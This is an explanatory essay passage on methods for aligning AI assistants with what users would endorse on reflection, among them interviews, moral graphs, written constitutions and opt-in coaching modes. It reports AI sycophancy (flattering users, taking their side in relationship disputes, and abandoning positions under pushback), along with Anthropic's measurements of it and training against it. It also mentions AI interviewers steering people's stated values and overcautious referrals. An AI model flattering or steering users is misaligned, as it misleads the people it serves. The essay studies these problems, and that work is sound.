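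A company could apply this method to the angry message by interviewing the user on a calm afternoon. It would show the user a few messages written to relatives, each with an assistant's reply, and ask which replies gave good help. Suppose the user rejects a reply that sharpened an insult. The interviewer suggests that the user dislikes insults, then asks whether it also matters that the relative can answer without losing face. The user says this matters even more. A reward model with that conversation in its prompt would probably score Answer B above Answer A, even though the user would pick A at midnight. If the company held the interview at midnight instead, the reward model might learn to agree with the angry user.

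Kumar and colleagues paid their raters $8 an hour, so a 16-minute interview costs about $2. Scoring answers costs more, because a language model has to read the whole interview each time. The researchers warn that this could be too expensive for large training runs.

### Asking which value is wiser

Most people won't sit through an interview before asking for advice. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposes interviewing a sample of the public instead and combining the results into one standard for everybody, called a moral graph.

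They define a value as something a person looks for when making a choice and cares about for its own sake. Someone picking a restaurant to catch up with an old friend might want a place that is intimate and open at the right time. The opening hours are only a practical matter, but the wish for intimacy reflects what the person cares about in the friendship.

People rarely describe their values this way unprompted, so a GPT-4 chatbot helps them. If someone offers a slogan, the chatbot asks about a time they lived by it, or what a person they admire would pay attention to. It then writes a "values card," a short list of things to look for in a particular kind of choice. In the trial, one question came from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A participant who first appeals to religious authority might end up with a card about helping her find people with more life experience to talk to.

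The next stage compares the cards. One value is wiser than another in some context if a person who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second, perhaps because the first clarifies what the second was really about. GPT-4 writes a short story about someone who moves from one value to the other, and participants say whether that person became wiser. If most say yes, the graph gets an arrow from the old value to the new one.

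Klingefjord and colleagues rank the values with PageRank, the method Google originally used to rank web pages, in which votes carry over from one value to the next. Suppose the question is how to help someone who is angry with a relative. One participant's card is about loyalty, a second is about finding words the person will still stand behind tomorrow, and a third is about leaving room to make up. If people judge the second card wiser than the first, and the third wiser than the second, the third gets some credit for both judgments. A grader that used the third card would prefer B.

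In the trial, 500 people, chosen to match the US population by age, sex and politics, spent a median of 15 minutes on one of three questions. They produced 85 values and 100 arrows. About 97% finished with a values card, and 89% said their value had a fair place in the graph, even if others had ranked another value above it. The arrows almost never formed a loop, in which people judged each value wiser than the last and arrived back at the first.

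The ranking also seemed to reflect experience. In 60 of the conversations about abortion, the participant said she had had an abortion or considered one. The value these women most often expressed, "Informed Autonomy," rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but fell slightly in a simple count of votes. Because this is one value on one topic, it is only a hint that the method can find expertise.

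The high approval figures are for the process and the graph. Nobody in the trial talked to an assistant trained on the graph, because the researchers left training for later work. For that training, the researchers suggest finding the top-ranked value for the situation and having people or a language model rate how well each answer follows it. The situation can change mid-conversation, so a different value might apply if the user stops drafting and starts to panic.

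The graph is also weak in the sister's case because the people who judged which value was wiser have never met her or the user. If the user has decided after months of thought that the family needs to hear something harsh, the graph would still favor the answer that leaves room to reconcile.

### The case for richer models of value

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly for methods like this one. All three moral graph authors contributed to that paper, so it isn't independent support for their method.

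One objection to relying on preferences is that they don't include people's reasons. A person who puts work ahead of relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to pressure from others, and their choices would look the same either way. Some economists discard choices that seem distorted, but this requires a standard for distortion that comes from somewhere other than the choices.

Plain written principles have a different problem, which is that they can be ambiguous. Suppose a developer tells an assistant to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers helps the student pass, refusing helps the student learn, and explaining the ideas without the answers does some of both. The word "helpful" doesn't determine which is right, so the assistant may decide differently from one conversation to the next.

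Edelman and colleagues want "thick models of value," which restrict what can count as a value without fixing which values people should hold. For example, a developer could require that a value matter for its own sake, or accept a new value as an improvement only if it corrects an error or omission in the old one. Under the second requirement, a switch from A to B would count as an improvement if the user had noticed something they missed earlier, such as whether the sister would listen, but not if they only felt guilty.

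Few such systems exist, and the researchers describe the approach as still mostly theoretical. It still requires outside judgment, since somebody has to decide what counts as an error or omission. But they have to state the rule they use, which gives other people something definite to dispute.

### Whether the interviewer steers the answers

An interviewer that helps people reflect can also influence what they conclude. In the farm study, several participants revised their definition of respect after seeing features the system suggested, though at least one kept their original view. The researchers count the revisions as a benefit of reflection. They may be right, but a persuasive interviewer that made odd suggestions about respect would also have led people to revise their definitions.

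The moral graph is more exposed to this problem. GPT-4 conducts the interview, writes the card and writes the story that participants vote on, and the researchers instructed it to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people and that they don't know by how much. Participants' approval of their own cards doesn't rule this out, because many people would accept a flattering, well-written account of what they care about. In the quarrel experiments, some participants called a chatbot "objective" when it had instructions to take their side.

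Edelman and colleagues raise the same worry about any long conversation with an AI, where it becomes hard to tell the preferences people would have reported on their own from the suggestions they merely accepted.

Researchers could measure the effect by randomly giving people different suggestions. Suppose the interviewer asks 100 users whether a relative should be able to answer without losing face, and another 100 whether it is important to be completely honest. If 70 of the first group but only 30 of the second get a standard about saving face, the choice of question accounts for the difference of 40 percentage points. For the stories, researchers could show half the participants a version in which the person moves in the opposite direction. If most people found both versions wise, the votes would be more a measure of GPT-4's storytelling than of wisdom.

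Some influence is unavoidable, since a question that never changed anyone's mind would be useless for reflection. This influence is less worrying if people can explain the new standard in their own words and still hold it a week later when no AI is prompting them.

### How a written standard enters training

Written standards don't require an interview. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its assistant to behave. It contains a version of the idea in Carlsmith's essay on idealized values, under which reliance on Claude is acceptable if users "would endorse [it] on reflection." For example, a user who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve.

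The document also tells Claude to give weight to users' "long-term flourishing" as well as their immediate interests, and to avoid sycophancy. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return to it because it does them good. But Askell and colleagues also want Claude to avoid assuming too much about what a user "really" wants and to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives.

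OpenAI's Model Spec also instructs its assistant not to be sycophantic. In the 2025 version, OpenAI says the assistant is there to help users rather than flatter them and should give honest criticism when they ask for feedback.

A rule like this has no effect until training connects it to particular answers. Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses its constitution to create artificial training data and to rank answers. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives an example involving relationship advice.

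1. Researchers looked for the ways users push back when Claude disagrees with them, such as criticizing its first assessment or adding a flood of one-sided detail.
2. They used these patterns to build invented conversations.
3. Claude wrote two answers to each.
4. A separate copy of Claude graded how well the answers followed the constitution.

Training can then favor the answer with the better grade, even if no user has rated it. The grader still has to distinguish flattery from deserved support, which is also the difficulty for the detector behind the agreement penalty.

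In the sister example, a grader would presumably mark A down for its praise. But B might lose points too, because the user asked for help with a message and B mostly suggests waiting. Askell and colleagues discuss a similar case, where a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with. They think Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to do the job as asked. By analogy, the best answer might warn that the message may start a longer fight, suggest waiting until morning, and then help with the wording anyway. Neither A nor B does all of this, and graders comparing two responses can reward such an answer only if the assistant happens to write it.

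Another grader could read the same document and choose B, since the sister's interests also count. Askell and colleagues accept some of this unpredictability because they generally prefer judgment to strict rules, which can go wrong in cases nobody foresaw. A model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the user, might learn that protecting itself matters more than helping people. Edelman and colleagues see this room for interpretation as a defect, because nobody can check in advance how the model will use it.

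### Whether Claude has become less sycophantic

Anthropic examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude what they should do in their personal lives. An AI grader checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position under pressure, kept its praise in proportion and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

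Relationships made up 12% of the conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones, because 25% of relationship conversations were sycophantic, compared with 9% of all conversations. In some of these, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. In others, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. Both resemble what A does for the user who is angry at their sister.

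The researchers think pushback is part of the reason Claude is more sycophantic in conversations about relationships. Users pushed back in 21% of these conversations, compared with 15% elsewhere, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But more frequent pushback explains only a little of the gap. If the 18% and 9% rates held for every topic, the rate for relationships would be 0.21 × 18% + 0.79 × 9% ≈ 11%, far below the actual 25%. Something else about these conversations must matter, perhaps that Claude can't hear from the other person.

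After the new training, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in a stress test on relationship advice. The test used real conversations in which earlier models had flattered the user. Opus 4.7 read those models' replies as if they were its own, which made it harder to stop flattering the user. It also improved on topics other than relationships, as did another new model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages seemed clingy. An older model changed its answer when the user objected, while Opus 4.7 said the texts weren't clingy but pointed out the anxious thoughts the user had described earlier.

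This is good evidence that the behavior declined on this test, but weaker evidence that the constitution caused the decline. Anthropic says it can't separate the effect of the new training data from the many other changes between models. The new models may also have scored better partly because the test consisted of conversations that earlier models had failed. And Anthropic wrote the standard, trained the models and supplied the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a blind spot in its idea of sycophancy could affect all three.

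More importantly for premise 5, nobody asked the users which answer they would prefer on reflection. The grader measured frankness, but a user could still prefer the warmer answer after a week of reflection. Anthropic suggests interviewing people after they receive guidance to learn what they did next, and interviewers could also ask them to judge the answer again. Anthropic also says it has begun to track honesty and respect for users' autonomy in its system cards, the reports it publishes on new models.

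### Letting users choose to hear criticism

Developers who don't want to guess which users would welcome frankness can let users say so in advance. In *Position*, Anderson and colleagues propose a well-being mode that would do this by requiring users to opt in. They would keep the usual approach for tasks such as coding and summarizing.

Users would pick a role for the assistant. A "concierge" does what they ask, a "collaborator" thinks the problem through with them, and a "coach" challenges them when it matters. When a coach pushes back, it should briefly give a reason based on the evidence or on goals the user has stated. The user can overrule it or switch to another role at any time.

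The researchers also want the assistant to notice patterns across many conversations. Suppose a user keeps asking whether someone's mixed signals mean they are interested. "They're probably just busy" may be a good answer once. After several weeks of the same question, it may be helping the user avoid looking honestly at the situation, and a rating of any single answer would not show this. The assistant could point out the pattern and ask whether the user wants a different kind of help.

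Someone who picks the coach on a calm afternoon expresses a second-order preference. At midnight, the coach could say, "You told me you wanted to make peace with her, and I don't think this message will do that." The user would find this harder to dismiss than B's general advice to wait, because the goal is their own.

But the choice is a weak commitment, because the user can switch to the concierge and get A a few seconds later. A company could offer an optional delay, so that a switch made at night takes effect the next morning. Few people may want the delay, since most people in the trials that Laibson describes turned down a commitment device. The people who most need a coach may also be the least likely to choose one.

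Anderson and colleagues argue that how the base model is trained still matters, because if training rewards immediate approval, a "coach" label or a new menu will work against what the model has learned. They want companies to disclose what they optimize each mode for, so that outsiders can compare the mode's behavior with that aim.

### Who decides what users would endorse

All these methods leave some decisions to the developer, which chooses the interviewer's questions, writes the constitution or defines what a coach does. When a grader decides that a user "would endorse" an answer on reflection, it is making a prediction about someone it can't consult. Such predictions tend to lean toward what the predictor approves of, and a developer also has commercial interests. It could conclude, for example, that users would on reflection endorse using its product every day.

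Amanda Askell, a lead author of the constitution, offers a partial reply in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). She accepts that people disagree about ethics but thinks cultures share much of it. For example, she says nobody likes being manipulated, and we like people "looking out for us without being paternalistic." This agreement is a reasonable basis for a rule against deceiving users about their mother's house, but it helps much less in deciding whether to give the widow comfort or an analysis, because either could count as looking out for her.

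Anderson and colleagues rely on choice and openness instead. They concede that an opt-in mode doesn't remove all paternalism, since default settings and labels also influence people. If a company calls one mode "coach" and another "flatterer", it has largely made the choice for its users. They want outsiders to audit the defaults and labels too.

Developers could also test their predictions of what users would prefer on reflection. Suppose a grader predicts that 200 users would prefer the franker of two answers after thinking it over. The developer asks them two days later, and 120 of them do. The grader was right 60% of the time, which would be a poor basis for overruling users. If it were right 90% of the time about false claims but only 55% about comfort, the developer could rely on it for false claims and leave comfort to users' settings. Users who don't reply would still be a problem.

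The table compares these methods with the ones that infer preferences from behavior or wait for outcomes.

| Method | Whose judgment | When they give it | Cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | The user's or a paid rater's | During or just after the chat | Free from users, about $1 to more than $10 per paid comparison | Rewards what pleases people at that moment |
| Inference from behavior | The user's, as the developer interprets it | Whenever the user acts | Low, because companies already keep the records | Depends on the developer's assumptions about people's mistakes |
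| Hindsight simulation | A rater's, often a simulated user's | After an invented outcome | Mostly computing | The simulator may lack the facts that matter |
| Follow-up question | The user's | Days or weeks later | About $4.50 to $11 per pair of ratings in one small trial | Few people reply, and those with regrets may be the least likely to |
| Reflective interview | The user's | Before the chat | 16 to 18 minutes per person, plus computing for every answer scored | The interviewer's suggestions can pass for the user's own views |
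| Moral graph | A sample of the public's | Once, in advance | About 15 minutes per participant, plus computing | Persuasive stories can sway the votes, and the result may not fit the individual |
| Written standard | The developer's, applied by an AI grader | In advance, then applied to each answer | Less than a cent per AI judgment, once someone has written the standard | Predictions about what users would endorse go unchecked |
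| Opt-in well-being mode | The user's choice of role, as the developer defines it | Before or during the chat | Unknown, and higher if training uses long-term outcomes | Those who would benefit most may not choose it |
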